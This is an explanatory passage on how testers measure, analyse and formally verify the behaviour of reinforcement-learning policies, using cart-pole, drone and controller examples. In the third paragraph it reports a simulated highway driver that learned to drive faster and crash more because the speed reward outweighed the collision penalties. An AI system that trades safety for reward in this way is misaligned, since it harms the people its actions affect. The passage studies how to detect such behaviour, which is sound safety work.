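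Once a tester has noticed a behaviour, they can measure it directly. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour measure as any function that assigns a number to a policy, with higher numbers for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. Its measure for tailgating is the average probability that the policy does not slow down in situations where a car is close to the one ahead.

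A measure of this kind could expose CartPole policy B without running it. The tester takes many pole angles and speeds, gives each to the policy with the cart at the middle and again at 2 m, and averages the absolute change in the probability of pushing left. If B ignores the cart's position, the result is exactly zero. A policy that steers the cart back to the middle has to respond to the cart's position, so its result would normally be above zero.

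Rachum and colleagues also trained a simulated highway driver with a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. Over the first 4 million steps, the share of episodes it survived rose from 4% to 85%. After that, the driver learned to go faster and collided more often, because the extra reward outweighed the penalties. To track this, they chose six situations in which a particular action had led to a crash two steps later, and averaged the probability of those actions.

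The measure depends heavily on the six situations chosen. Another policy might never enter them but crash in others, and it would still get a low score. Even a well-chosen measure only shows how strong a behaviour is, and someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

### Starting from the accidents to prevent

Hazard analysis starts by setting the criterion for safety. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. Analysts list the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. They divide the task into phases and ask how the policy could cause a hazard in each. It might fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time, or act too weakly or for too long. They then test those cases under disturbances and use the results to set operating limits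 or change the training.

Senczyszyn and colleagues applied this to a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. They flew it past a tree 20 times in each wind condition. It succeeded every time in still air and in winds of 2.25 m/s, but in only 95% of flights at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. Even in still air, some flights counted as successful came closer than 0.25 m to the tree, a violation that the success rate alone doesn't show.

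The researchers conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resemble those in training. Their results don't support this. The drone broke its separation rule in the easiest condition, and one failure in 20 flights is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. They propose training with stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close, but do not report how the retrained drone performed. They also acknowledge that the method may miss some hazards.

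### What a proof can certify

Formal verification can cover every state in a chosen set, including states that no test has reached. Take the machine from the stability examples, whose deviation grows by 10% a step without control, with the controller $u = -0.218x$. Add an unknown disturbance w of at most 0.1 per step:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t - 0.218x_t + w_t = 0.882x_t + w_t$$

If the deviation is at most 1 now, it is at most 0.882 + 0.1 = 0.982 at the next step. By repeating this argument, a tester can prove that the deviation never exceeds 1 however long the machine runs, which no number of clean episodes could prove.

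The proof is this short because the controller is a single multiplication. Many neural networks use units that either pass on their input or output zero, and each combination of active and inactive units can give a different formula for the policy. Ten such units allow up to 1,024 combinations, and 50 allow about a quadrillion. The network that Lange and colleagues used on their cart-pole has 512 in its first two hidden layers. Verification software can rule out many combinations at once, so it has no fixed limit on the number of units it can handle. But Zolfagharian and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. According to Senczyszyn and colleagues, verification methods typically need a simplified version of the policy.

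Checking the network alone can show, for example, that a car's policy always brakes when it is within a certain distance of a wall. Proving that the car stops in time also requires a model of the brakes, the road and the delay between decisions. If the policy uses a camera, the proof also requires a model of what the camera would show in each state.

The proof holds only if that model is accurate. If the machine's deviation actually grows by 15% a step, the loop is still stable, but a constant disturbance of 0.1 pushes the deviation past 1 after 17 steps. The same calculation shows that the guarantee holds for any growth rate up to 11.8%, as long as the disturbance stays within 0.1. An engineer can measure the growth rate and the disturbance on the real machine instead of waiting for a rare failure.
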